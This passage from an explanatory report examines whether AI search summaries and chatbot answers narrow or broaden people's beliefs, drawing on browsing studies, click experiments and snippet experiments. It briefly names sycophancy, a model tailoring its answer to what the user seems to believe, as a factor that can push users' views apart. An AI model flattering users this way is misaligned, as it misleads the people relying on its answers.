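# Do Single AI-Written Answers Narrow or Broaden What People Believe?

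## What changes when a list of links becomes one answer

For most of the web's history, search engines showed the pages that matched a query as a ranked list of links. People read the titles, opened a page or two and worked out an answer for themselves. An answer engine instead writes one answer from several sources. That answer may be an AI summary, which appears above the links on a search results page, or a reply from a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Google's chief executive reported in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) that AI Overviews, the company's AI summaries, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, and that AI Mode, its conversational form of search, had more than 1 billion.

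The change matters for belief because people tend to choose reading that agrees with their existing views, a habit called selective exposure. *Feeling validated versus being correct* (2009), a meta-analysis of studies that offered people a choice between agreeable and disagreeable material, found a moderate preference for agreeable material (an effect of 0.36 standard deviations). When a search engine gives one finished answer, people have much less opportunity to select links this way. It is hard to say whether their beliefs then become broader or narrower, partly because "narrower" can mean either that one person takes in fewer considerations or that many people come to hold more similar views.

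### How a query becomes a page

A conventional search engine matches a query against its index, a stored record of the pages its crawler has visited. It then ranks the matches and lists the top ones, each with a title and a short extract. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems and got nine or ten ordinary links per query on Google's first page. Google sets the order of the links, and the reader decides which to open and when to stop.

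A featured snippet is a box above the list of links that shows a passage copied from one web page as a direct answer. Google says on its help page that it chooses snippets for how well they answer the question and how helpful they are. On civic, historical, medical and scientific matters, they also should not contradict well-established or expert consensus. Ordinary links are exempt from this rule, so a page that fails it can still appear in the list below. Google therefore had an editorial standard for single answers before AI wrote any of them. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) describes the snippet as part of a longer shift from compiling sources, to recommending a single one, to extracting the answer from it, and warns that the convenience has greater drawbacks for users and developers than they might expect.

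AI summaries and chatbots with search work in mostly the same way. The system first fetches documents, and a language model then writes from them, a technique engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The process starts with the user's query, which in a chatbot comes with everything the user typed earlier in the conversation.

Next the system rewrites the query. In Google's version, which its guide for website owners calls query fan-out, the model generates a set of related searches and runs them at the same time. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the extra searches might cover the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. ChatGPT can also run searches in sequence. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer treatment. ChatGPT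 turns the question into a few keywords, reviews the first results and may then send a narrower query about one particular drug. If the memory feature is on, ChatGPT can also use stored facts about the user in the search. A vegan in San Francisco who asks only for nearby restaurants may set off a search for good vegan restaurants there.

The system then retrieves pages. Google uses the same index and core ranking systems as for its ordinary results, while ChatGPT sometimes sends its rewritten queries to outside search providers. The system next selects passages from the retrieved pages, a step about which the companies publish little. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) built a working imitation for an experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, which makes the step visible. For each of three controversial topics, they collected 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9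 were neutral, a much tidier collection than the open web. Their system found the chunks of text closest in meaning to the user's query and gave them, with the conversation so far, to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, which wrote the reply under instructions to work from the retrieved text and stay neutral.

Last, the system attaches citations. Google increased the number of links in AI Overviews and AI Mode in October 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*). But a linked source may not support the sentence next to it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four answer engines by Liu and colleagues, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements. Those systems are old now, but OpenAI still advises users to open cited sources and check them.

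Not every query goes through this whole process. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews are meant to appear where they can add something to ordinary results. Huang and colleagues got an AI Overview for 57.8% of their queries, ranging from 84% in business to 32% in travel and technology. A chatbot may also skip the search and answer only from what the model learned in training.

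### Where a person's belief enters, and where the system chooses

When someone uses a search engine, their prior beliefs can affect how they word the query, which link they pick and how they weigh what they read. Someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them may type "caffeine health risks", which is a directional query, meaning one worded toward a particular conclusion. When reading, people tend to accept evidence that confirms their beliefs at face value and scrutinize evidence that contradicts them. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* traces this pattern to work by Lord and colleagues. The same review includes an old objection from Freedman and Sears, who argued that much of the apparent selectivity in people's choices comes from their education, occupation and social ties, which expose them to agreeable material they never looked for.

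An answer engine removes most of the link-picking but leaves the other two. It may even make wording matter more, since a conversation encourages follow-up questions. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported in August 2026 that some desktop searches now open with a fully expanded AI Overview and a follow-up box that leads into AI Mode. A reader who would once have scrolled to the links can instead type a second question shaped by the same belief. Prior belief can also affect the answer without any action by the user, through stored memories or personal data. Google expanded the use of such data in its AI search to nearly 200 countries in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google Search gets agents, a new search box and Gemini 3.5* (2026).

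The system now does much of what the reader used to do. It decides whether to answer, which searches to run, which sources to use and how heavily, and how confident to sound. Huang and colleagues measured several of these choices. An OpenAI model with web search cited a median of three sources per answer. Social media made up 0.1% of its citations, compared with 13.4% of the links in ordinary Google results. When social media and forum posts were cited, the summaries underused their content by up to 22 percentage points. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were 40% rarer when the model searched than when it wrote from memory. They were 60% rarer in Google's AI Overviews than in the OpenAI model's answers from memory, though this comparison mixes the effect of searching with the difference between the two companies' models. The OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, was small and is now dated.

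All these choices can produce slant, the direction in which an answer leans on a contested question. An answer's slant doesn't always match that of its sources. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with two political quizzes. Truth Search, the chatbot of the conservative social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of conservative outlets but scored left of center on both quizzes. As Brookings concedes, forced-choice quizzes are a rough proxy for the questions people actually ask, but the mismatch is a reason not to judge an answer's slant by the sources it cites.

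### Two opposed hypotheses

Sharma and colleagues hypothesize that a single answer may expose users to a wider range of viewpoints, because a neutral model draws on several retrieved articles and users don't have to choose which one to read. A person who would have opened only the article that agreed with them would also get the substance of the others. This depends on users' choice of links having substantially narrowed what they read, and on the system's selection being less lopsided than theirs. Sharma and colleagues also suggest how conversational search could increase bias. Earlier research on spoken search found that people use wordier and more subjective language in conversation than in a search box, so they may put more of their opinion into the query and bias the answer through their wording instead of their choice of links.

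The rival hypothesis is that one answer moves many people toward one source's view. Grisold and Schneider's *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes a version in which millions of people repeatedly consult AI tools, whose output gradually changes what seems acceptable or reasonable. No single answer has to persuade anyone much. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which the system's output shapes people's beliefs, which then become training data for the system.

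However, results pages were also under central control, because one company ranked the links for nearly everyone. Huang and colleagues found that Wikipedia appeared in ordinary Google results for 81% of queries, while AI Overviews cited it for 28% and the OpenAI model with search for 49%. People can also choose among answer engines that cite different sources. The 100 domains that the OpenAI model cited most overlapped by just 24% with the top 100 for AI Overviews. But this variety keeps beliefs varied only if people use different engines and the different sources lead to different conclusions.

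The two hypotheses suggest opposite effects, but they can both be true because they apply at different levels. A single answer could remove the choice of links from one person's reading and also move many people across a population toward one view.

### Breadth within a person, spread between people

Breadth is how many relevant considerations and positions a person encounters and takes into account. Spread is how far apart different people's beliefs are. The usual measure is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a person's belief and the group's average. Convergence is a decrease in spread.

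Breadth and spread can change independently of each other. For example, a town might be about to vote on a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the center.

Suppose every resident reads the same full answer, which covers traffic, air quality, shop trade and the cost to low-paid drivers. People who had thought about only one of these issues now know about all four. Many also settle near cautious support, so residents' opinions vary less than before.

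The same answer could also push people apart, increasing both breadth and spread. Residents who were lukewarm because they lacked information may learn how the charge would affect them. A nurse who drives in for night shifts might then turn against it, while the parent of an asthmatic child might become a firm supporter.

Now suppose the answer is two sentences long and mentions only shorter journeys. Residents who would have opened three articles read only this answer, and most end up mildly in favor for the same reason. Breadth and spread both fall, which is the outcome critics of answer engines usually have in mind.

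In the remaining case, opponents ask what the charge will cost them and supporters ask how it will clean the air. Each side reads only the answer to its own question. Breadth falls because everyone knows less about the other side's case than they might have learned from a list of links, and spread rises because the two camps move further apart.

### A simple averaging model

A small model shows what decides the direction of spread. It is an illustration and leaves out most of what happens when people read. Put each resident's view of the charge on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for), and put the position of the answer they read on the same scale. Then

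new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × the answer's position

The weight w is how far a person's belief moves toward the answer, as a fraction of the initial distance between them. At w = 0 the person ignores the answer, and at w = 1 they adopt it completely.

Psychologists call the same quantity the "weight of advice". They ask a person for a numerical estimate, show them someone else's, and ask again. The weight is how far the person's estimate moved, divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, the averages were 0.38 and 0.41 for two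 AI advisers and 0.44 for a human expert. A statistical fit to the same experiment gave higher weights, from 0.55 to 0.65, and ranked the AI adviser with the lowest average first, so the result depends a good deal on the method. All these figures are for estimates and forecasts. People may well hold on harder to a political opinion than to a guess at the distance between two cities, so the example below uses a lower weight, w = 0.2.

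The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, follows in two steps. Measure every quantity from its own average, and the rule keeps its form: a person's new distance from the average is (1 − w) times their old distance plus w times the answer's distance from the average answer. Square both sides and average over everyone:

Var(new) = (1 − w)² Var(old) + w² Var(answer) + 2w(1 − w) Cov(old, answer)

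The last term contains the covariance, which is positive when people with higher old beliefs tend to get answers with higher positions, and zero when the answers are unrelated to the old beliefs. With w = 0.2, the coefficients of the three terms are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32.

If half the town starts at 2.5 and half at 7.5, the average is 5, the standard deviation is 2.5 and the variance is 6.25.

| What people get | Standard deviation of answers | Covariance with old beliefs | New variance | New standard deviation |
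|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer for all | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.0 |
| Answers that vary, but not with old beliefs | 2.5 | 0 | 4.25 | 2.1 |
| Answers that match each user's own view | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Answers aligned with users' views but more extreme | 4 | 10 | 7.84 | 2.8 |

With one answer at 5 for everyone, the camps move to 3 and 7. When each answer matches what the user already believes, nobody moves. In the last row, opponents get an answer at 1 and supporters get one at 9, and the camps move apart to 2.2 and 7.8. The second row is perhaps the least obvious. Answers can differ a lot from user to user and still bring beliefs closer together, as long as the differences are unrelated to what users already believed. Even if such answers varied as much as a 0-to-10 scale allows, the new standard deviation would be only about 2.2.

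The average belief does not show how the spread of beliefs changes. Adding one point to every answer in the table raises the town's average by 0.2 in every row but leaves the four standard deviations unchanged. So if an experiment reports only a 0.2-point shift toward the charge, the town's beliefs could be converging, splitting or staying equally spread out. Conversely, giving everyone one answer at 5 cuts the spread by a fifth without changing the average.

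The model assumes that everyone gives the answer the same weight, and this assumption strongly affects the predicted spread of beliefs. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 89 people estimated the proportions of two colors on a screen with the help of a machine's recommendation. A simple averaging rule best described how most of them used it. But the paper also describes earlier work by Soll and Larrick, in which the average weight hid a mix of trials where people ignored the advice and trials where they adopted it entirely. If the whole town gets a single answer at 9 and everyone moves a fifth of the way toward it, the average becomes 5.8 and the standard deviation falls to 2.0. If instead a fifth of each camp adopts the answer and the rest ignore it, the average is again 5.8, but the standard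 deviation rises to about 2.7. A single answer can therefore widen the spread when it is far from the average and only a minority adopts it.

Biased weighing also slows convergence. If supporters give that same answer a weight of 0.3 and opponents only 0.1, the standard deviation falls from 2.5 to 2.4 instead of 2.0.

Repetition, by contrast, narrows the spread of beliefs. If everyone got the same answer in each of five rounds and gave it a weight of 0.2, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.8, provided nothing else pushed people apart between rounds. Acemoglu and colleagues use an updating rule of the same form, except that it uses a weighted average of the beliefs around a person where this one uses the person's old belief. Under their conditions, the whole population ends at a common belief with or without the AI system, so their model is useful for studying whether the shared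 belief is accurate but not much use for studying whether people come to share one.

### Which evidence bears on which part

Experiments on persuasion, and those that place an answer box above search results, provide evidence about w because the experimenter fixes the answer's position and records how far people move. Their results show whether the spread of beliefs changed only if they include the standard deviation before and after, or at least show who moved.

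Researchers can measure the variance of the answers through audits, by putting questions to the systems and comparing the replies. The covariance is harder to measure. Submitting the same sentence from a hundred accounts can detect personalization by account, but it misses differences that arise because people with different views would word the question differently. Experiments on query wording help measure those differences, as does research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. Grisold and Schneider varied both agreeableness and personalization in their simulated group discussions, and both can make answers depend on who is asking.

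Homogenization experiments compare how much views or ideas vary among people who used the same chatbot and among people who did not, so they don't need to estimate the separate terms in the equation. Models of whole groups repeat the single step over many rounds. The equation does not include breadth, since a resident can arrive at 6 after reading one argument or ten. Evidence on breadth has to come from what people read and can recall. Browsing records cover the reading, showing which links people opened when they had a list and how many they still open when an answer appears above it.

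## What browsing records show about choosing and clicking links

A single answer can keep people from picking links that suit their beliefs, but this matters only to the extent that they picked links that way before. To measure how much they did, a researcher needs to know both which links the search engine displayed and which ones the person opened for the same search. Clicks alone are ambiguous, because a conservative who reaches mostly conservative sites through Google may have skipped the liberal ones, or Google may not have listed any.

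Most of the evidence predates AI summaries, which Google introduced in 2024. It describes how people in the 2010s and in 2020 used results pages made up mainly of links.

### What partisans saw and what they opened

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) collected both records in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*. Volunteers in the United States installed a browser extension that saved each Google results page that appeared on their screens. It captured 105,327 pages from 276 people around the 2018 midterm elections and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. These figures come from the preprint. The version *Nature* published in 2023 has slightly smaller samples of 275 and 418 people, according to Northeastern University.

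The researchers also recorded which results people opened and which news sites they visited by any route, including bookmarks and typed addresses. They scored each site by who shared it on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). *The New York Times* scores −0.26 and Fox News scores 0.61. The score describes a site's audience, so a zero doesn't mean its reporting is neutral.

Their main measure is the partisan gap, the difference between the average score for strong Republicans and the average score for strong Democrats.

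| News sources | Partisan gap, 2018 | Partisan gap, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Opened from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The increase from the first row to the second is the closest thing in these data to a measure of motivated link-picking. It was 0.044 in 2018 and 0.059 in 2020, or about 5% and 7% of the distance between *The New York Times* and Fox News. On average, partisans leaned only slightly toward agreeable links.

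Even this small increase may overstate how much people choose. Someone who types the name of a favorite news site into Google and clicks the first result adds to the second row without comparing links. When Robertson and colleagues accounted for the words in people's queries, strong Republicans still opened sources to the right of those that independents opened, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020. Strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents. On the other hand, the scores apply to whole sites, so they don't reflect a reader's choice of the one opinion piece they agree with in a newspaper they usually disagree with.

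The first row shows that Google's results differed little between the two camps. Queries and demographic traits such as age accounted for much of the difference, so some of what looks like the search engine's effect came from how users worded their queries.

A small group of people also behaves very differently from the average. In 2020, 7% of participants accounted for 90% of clicks from Google to news sites that journalists and researchers rated unreliable. Unreliable sites aren't necessarily ones that readers agree with, but the pattern suggests that changing the results page could affect a few people a lot and the rest hardly at all.

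Laboratory studies suggest more selective choice than browsing records do. Flaxman, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption*, cite three experiments in which people tended to choose news articles from outlets that matched their politics. The meta-analysis of selective exposure found a similar tendency. The difference is probably due in part to the options people are given. An experimenter can put an item that matches someone's views next to one that doesn't and label both clearly. But earlier audits cited by Robertson and colleagues found that Google's news results come largely from the same mainstream national outlets whoever is searching. Most searches also have nothing to do with politics.

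### Distance between readers and variety within one reader's diet

Flaxman and colleagues had a much larger set of browsing records, but without the results pages. They started with 1.2 million American users of the Bing Toolbar, an add-on for Internet Explorer, between March and May 2013. They kept only the 50,383 people (4%) who had read at least ten substantive news articles and two opinion pieces in that time, so their sample was the users with the strongest interest in news.

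The researchers estimated each outlet's "conservative share", the fraction of its readers who had voted Republican in the last presidential election. They based the estimate on how people had voted in the places where the outlet was popular. Among the twenty most popular outlets, the share ranged from 0.30 for the BBC to 0.61 for Newsmax. A reader's score is the typical conservative share of the outlets they read.

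Their measure of ideological distance compares two readers drawn at random. If readers' scores have standard deviation σ, the average squared difference between two of them is 2σ², because each reader contributes a variance of σ². The distance is the square root of that average, √2 × σ. It measures the spread in people's reading, not in their beliefs.

| How readers reached the article | Distance, news reports | Distance, opinion pieces | Share of news reading | Share of opinion reading |
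|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, through the outlet's own site | 0.11 | 0.13 | 79% | 67% |
| Search engine | 0.12 | 0.20 | 14% | 23% |
| Social media and email | 0.12 | 0.17 | 6% | 10% |
| Google News | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Search made little difference to how far apart readers of news reports were. For opinion pieces, readers who came through a search engine were further apart than readers who came by any other route. The distance between them was 0.20, roughly that between CNN and the conservative *National Review*. But opinion pieces reached through search made up only about 1% of all the news and opinion reading in the sample.

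Search was also associated with more exposure to the other side. Flaxman and colleagues calculated what fraction of each person's articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets came from the side they read less. This fraction was below 20% for every route to the news, but it was higher for search and social media than for direct visits, because people who go straight to a news site tend to return to the same one. Of all readers, 78% got most of their news from a single publication. Search took people to more outlets, and different people to different outlets, so each person read more widely while differences between people also grew.

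These results seem to conflict with those of Robertson and colleagues, who found a smaller partisan gap in clicks from Google than in browsing as a whole, but the two measures differ. The distance between two random readers counts every difference in what they read, including differences that come from where they live or what topics they follow. The partisan gap counts only differences that line up with party, so it is the better measure of whether people pick links that suit their views. Flaxman and colleagues could not tell whether personalized results, differently worded queries or selective clicking had pushed search users apart. The saved results pages suggest that personalization was the least important of the three, at least in 2018 and 2020.

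Surveys in four countries support the finding on breadth. Fletcher and Nielsen (2018), in *Automated Serendipity*, used answers collected in early 2017 from about 2,000 people each in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany and Spain. They compared people who said they had searched for a news story in the past week with otherwise similar people who had not. In all four countries, the searchers used more online news sources and were more likely to use outlets from both left and right. In the United Kingdom and Germany, just under half of the searchers used outlets from both sides, compared with a quarter of the others.

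Fletcher and Nielsen found that people who searched for news used a more balanced mix of sources than people who didn't. They had expected the opposite because they thought personalized results would favor each user's own side. In Britain and Germany, searchers used about three sources from their preferred side for each one from the other side, compared with six to one among people who didn't search for news. The difference was small in Spain, and in the United States it was not statistically significant after adjustment. These results rely on what people remembered and reported. Google was one of the survey's 14 funders, but the funders had no part in the analysis.

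The Reuters Institute's *Why people that use search, social, and aggregators have more diverse news* describes later work by the same authors, using actual browsing data. The polling company YouGov tracked visits to 21 British news sites over one month in 2017, for around 3,000 people according to The Next Web's *Study* (2021). Almost half of the stories that people reached directly came from the BBC, compared with 15 to 20% of those they reached through search engines, social media or news aggregators.

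People who use search more may simply be more curious, so the researchers also compared each person's browsing from week to week. When someone used search more than usual, their mix of outlets was more varied than usual, and in weeks with more direct visits it was less varied. Fixed traits such as education can't explain this, although a big news event could still make people both search more and read more widely in the same week. The extra variety also included more partisan outlets on both sides, since British newspapers, unlike the BBC, have no duty to be impartial. Variety was low overall, with the median person using three of the 21 sites during the month.

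Without a results page, then, most people would have gone to a favorite news site rather than carefully surveyed opinion. Lists of links gave people some room to pick sources they agreed with, but also led them to sources they wouldn't have visited by habit.

### Searching can strengthen a false belief

More sources do not always leave people better informed. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments and found that searching online to check a false story could make people more likely to believe it. Media literacy courses recommend such searches when a story looks doubtful.

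This can happen even if the searcher is unbiased. A false story that appeared yesterday may have no rebuttals yet, and a search for its distinctive phrases may return mostly pages that repeat it. These pages then look to the searcher like several independent confirmations.

Searching doesn't always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos, searched the internet and rated the videos again. The average rating for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, about a third of a standard deviation. Because the study only compared ratings before and after, people might have become more skeptical on second thought even without searching. Together, the two results suggest that the effect of searching depends largely on the claim and on what the search engine finds.

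We therefore shouldn't assume that people who use an ordinary results page end up neutral or well informed. If an AI summary leaves people believing something false, we should compare that belief with what they would have believed after an ordinary search, which may have been the same falsehood or a worse one.

### An experiment that hid the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomized experiment on how AI summaries affect clicks. In January 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Their browsing history also had to show at least ten visits to Google and at least 25 different sites over the previous 20 days, which excluded people who used the computer mostly to fill in surveys.

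The 1,065 participants installed a browser extension and earned a bonus if they kept it for two weeks. The extension recorded their searches, scrolling and clicks, and it assigned each of them at random to one of three groups:

- 396 people saw Google's normal results page, with an AI summary whenever Google supplied one.
- 374 people saw the same page without AI summaries. The extension removed each summary as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space.
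- For 295 people, every search opened in Google's AI Mode.

Of the 770 people in the first two groups, 713 stayed active for the full two weeks. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether anything had changed, so they are unlikely to have altered their behavior to suit the researchers.

The April 2026 draft reports a 38% drop in organic clicks, meaning clicks on non-ad links to outside websites. The latest revision, dated June 17, 2026, puts the drop at 39.8%, which the abstract in the Toulouse School of Economics' *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026) confirms. The figures below come from the revision, as PPC Land reported them, except where the April draft is named.

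Google produced an AI summary for about 41% of searches. The extension logged the summaries it hid, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one. People made 0.37 organic clicks per search when the summary was visible and 0.62 when it was hidden. The share of searches that ended without an organic click was 54% with the summary hidden and 73% with it visible, a relative increase of 34.5%. Clicks on ads and on Google's own features, such as the image tab, did not change measurably.

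Searches for which Google produced no summary served as a check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, so the two groups should have clicked about equally often. In the April draft, they made 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference well within chance. The summaries also did not lead people to search more often, which could have made up for the lost clicks. In the draft, people made 0.64 clicks per search across all searches with summaries hidden and 0.52 with the normal page, a drop of about a fifth.

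The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. Summaries lower down made no measurable difference. But Google may place summaries lower for queries where people would click through anyway, so the position itself may not be the cause.

The April draft also breaks down the lost clicks by link position. When the extension hid a summary that would have been at the top, the first result got 0.23 clicks per search, the second 0.09 and the third 0.05. When the summary was visible, these fell to 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02. The steep decline from first to third suggests that many people take the top result, which is often the most relevant one, and so leave most of the choice to Google.

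Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people returned to the results with the back button, how often they left a page within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. The visits that disappeared therefore appear to have been about as serious as the ones that remained. This does not support Google's argument that the clicks people still make after seeing a summary are of higher quality, which would mean that the lost clicks were mostly to pages people left at once.

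At the end of the study, participants who had seen the summaries and those who had not gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction with Google, quality of information and ease of finding things. Ratings for satisfaction and quality were around 4 out of 5. However, people may be poor judges of what they failed to learn, and they can be satisfied with a narrow or mistaken answer.

AI Mode reduced clicks more, to 0.36 per search compared with 0.53 on the normal page. The true gap may be wider, because the researchers counted a whole conversation, including any follow-up questions, as one search. Satisfaction was 1.14 points lower than with the normal page. But many people in this group removed the extension or found ways around it, so those who remained were no longer a random sample. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat the results as exploratory. The extension also sent people to AI Mode for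 every search, including searches for a particular website. People who choose a chatbot for a suitable question may well be more satisfied with it.

### How the experiment compares with Pew's records

The Pew Research Center analyzed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults, 58% of whom came across at least one AI summary that month. The data covered 68,879 Google searches, according to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*. Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reported that people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to a page with a summary and on 15% of visits to a page without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

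Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pew did compare different searches with one another, so if Google tends to show summaries for simple questions, people might click less on those pages whether or not a summary is there. In the April draft of the experiment, once the extension had hidden the summaries, searches that would have had one got 0.61 clicks, and other searches got 0.66. At least in that sample, differences between the queries explain little of the drop.

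The two studies' click rates are harder to reconcile. With a summary on the page, 27% of searches in the experiment led to an organic click, compared with 8% in Pew's data. Some of the difference may be because Pew counted visits to a results page, while Agarwal and Sen counted unique searches. Agarwal and Sen's participants were also active desktop users from a survey platform. The relative drop in clicks, between 40% and 50%, is therefore more trustworthy than either study's estimate of how often people click.

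### Fewer choices and fewer pages

We can roughly estimate how much partisan link-picking written answers could remove. Suppose everyone read a summary instead of opening news links from Google, and each summary had the same average slant as the links on the page. The partisan gap in what people read through search would then fall from the value in the second row of Robertson and colleagues' table to the value in the first, a drop of 42% on the 2018 figures and 61% on the 2020 figures.

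In practice the reduction would be much smaller. Summaries appeared on fewer than half of the searches in the experiment and removed about two-fifths of the clicks on those. Search also accounted for only about a seventh of news reading in 2013, and the partisan gap was widest in browsing as a whole. Summaries on a results page do not change which sites people visit out of habit. The calculation also depends on opponents and supporters of a policy getting summaries with the same slant when they type similar queries, which audits would need to test.

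Breadth is harder to judge, because the lost clicks have to be weighed against the summary that replaced them. Few people used to open several articles and compare them, though critics of answer engines sometimes imagine that they did. Even with the summaries hidden, people opened fewer than two pages for every three searches, and more than half of the searches led to no page. For searches with a summary, the average loss was a quarter of a page visit. A summary that fairly describes the positions of three sources could easily give someone who opens so few pages more to consider than the list of links did.

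It could also give less, because a page usually contains more detail than a paragraph about it, including the qualifications and the reasons for a view. The visits that disappear may also be ones that add more variety than most. In the British browsing data, people's direct visits went largely to one familiar outlet, while search and the other intermediaries took them to a wider range. If summaries replace visits that come through intermediaries, people lose more variety than a count of lost clicks shows. The links inside summaries do little to compensate. Agarwal and Sen reported in an article on their results that these links received about 8% of all clicks in the experiment. The 39.8% drop already accounts for those clicks, since the researchers counted clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page.

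Which of these effects is larger depends on two things the researchers did not record. The first is the slant of the pages that people stopped visiting. Agarwal and Sen have reported a clear drop in clicks for informational searches and uncertain estimates for other types of query, but they have not broken the results down by the politics of the site or by whether the question was contested. If the lost clicks were mainly to sites that shared the reader's views, summaries reduced selective exposure. If they were a cross-section of all clicks, people read less of everything in the same proportions as before. The second is what the summaries contained and whether people read them carefully.

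Neither the browsing studies nor the field experiment measured what people believed as a result of what they read. Flaxman and colleagues state that they studied news consumption, not its effects on votes or policy preferences. The preregistration for the experiment, Agarwal and Sen's *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, scrolling, time on the page and attitudes to search. The final survey asked about trust in AI-generated information, which was about the same in all three groups after two weeks, but not about health, politics or anything else people might have looked up. Aslett and colleagues did measure belief, as did the study of COVID-19 videos, but both looked at ordinary searching. The 39.8% drop in clicks therefore does not show a 39.8% drop in breadth, or any particular change in spread. A person who reads one summary in place of one article may end up with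 the same opinion, depending partly on the position the summary takes.

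## Experiments with answer boxes on search pages

Researchers measure how an answer affects beliefs by building their own results pages, choosing what goes at the top, and comparing the opinions of people who read different pages.

### Earlier experiments on rankings

The first experiments of this kind changed only the order of the links. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (2015), Epstein and Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more toward the candidate whom the top results favored, and few people noticed the bias. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a later replication, includes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which only 8.6% recognized the bias. On average, those who recognized it moved even further toward the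 favored candidate than those who did not.

This search engine manipulation effect has two possible causes. People might give more weight to what they read first, or they might mostly open pages near the top, which all come from one side, and then adopt the majority view among the pages they opened. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two in a preregistered experiment (they published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data). Their 364 participants had mild views on questions such as whether zoos should exist. Each participant got a page of ten real search results, five from each side. Only the order varied, from well mixed to all of one side above all of the other.

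Seven in ten participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, and the average size of the change was about the same regardless of the order of the search results. But this main test measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so it could not show whether people had moved toward the side at the top. An unplanned comparison suggests that some did. On the most lopsided pages, attitudes moved 0.50 points toward support when supporting results came first and 0.17 points toward opposition when opposing results did.

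Draws and colleagues think that what people read explains this better than the order in which they read it. Participants clicked more on the upper results, and those who opened a larger share of supporting pages became more supportive (a correlation of 0.34). The 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from each side showed no sign of moving toward the view at the top of the list. Participants' earlier opinions also did not predict which side's pages they opened, which fits the browsing records, where choosing links to suit one's opinions played a small role. If people mostly follow the majority of what they read, text they can read without clicking may influence them more than a link in the same place.

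### Correct and incorrect medical snippets

Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, asked 96 people in the United Kingdom whether certain treatments work, for example whether melatonin helps with jet lag. They took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine the clinical evidence on a treatment. Each participant answered four questions, each one before and after reading a results page, and saw a different kind of page for each question.

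| Featured snippet on the page | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Incorrect | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Opposite to the participant's first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

The percentages are more reliable than the paper's significance tests, which give values too large for a sample of 96 people. The researchers may have counted each participant's ten ratings as separate cases. The drop after an incorrect snippet is too large to plausibly be due to chance, while the gain from a correct one is less certain.

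The incorrect snippet changed which answer most people gave, but left the group almost as divided as before. Before reading it, 62.5% of people answered correctly, and afterward 67.7% answered incorrectly.

People also became more confident whether or not the snippet was correct. On a seven-point scale, average confidence rose from 3.5 to 4.9 with a correct snippet and from 3.4 to 4.9 with an incorrect one. On pages with no snippet, it rose less, from 3.6 to 4.4. Among participants who had been unsure of their first answer, 80% were wrong after reading an incorrect snippet, compared with 44% of those who had been confident.

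### Adopting a snippet's reasons as well as its stance

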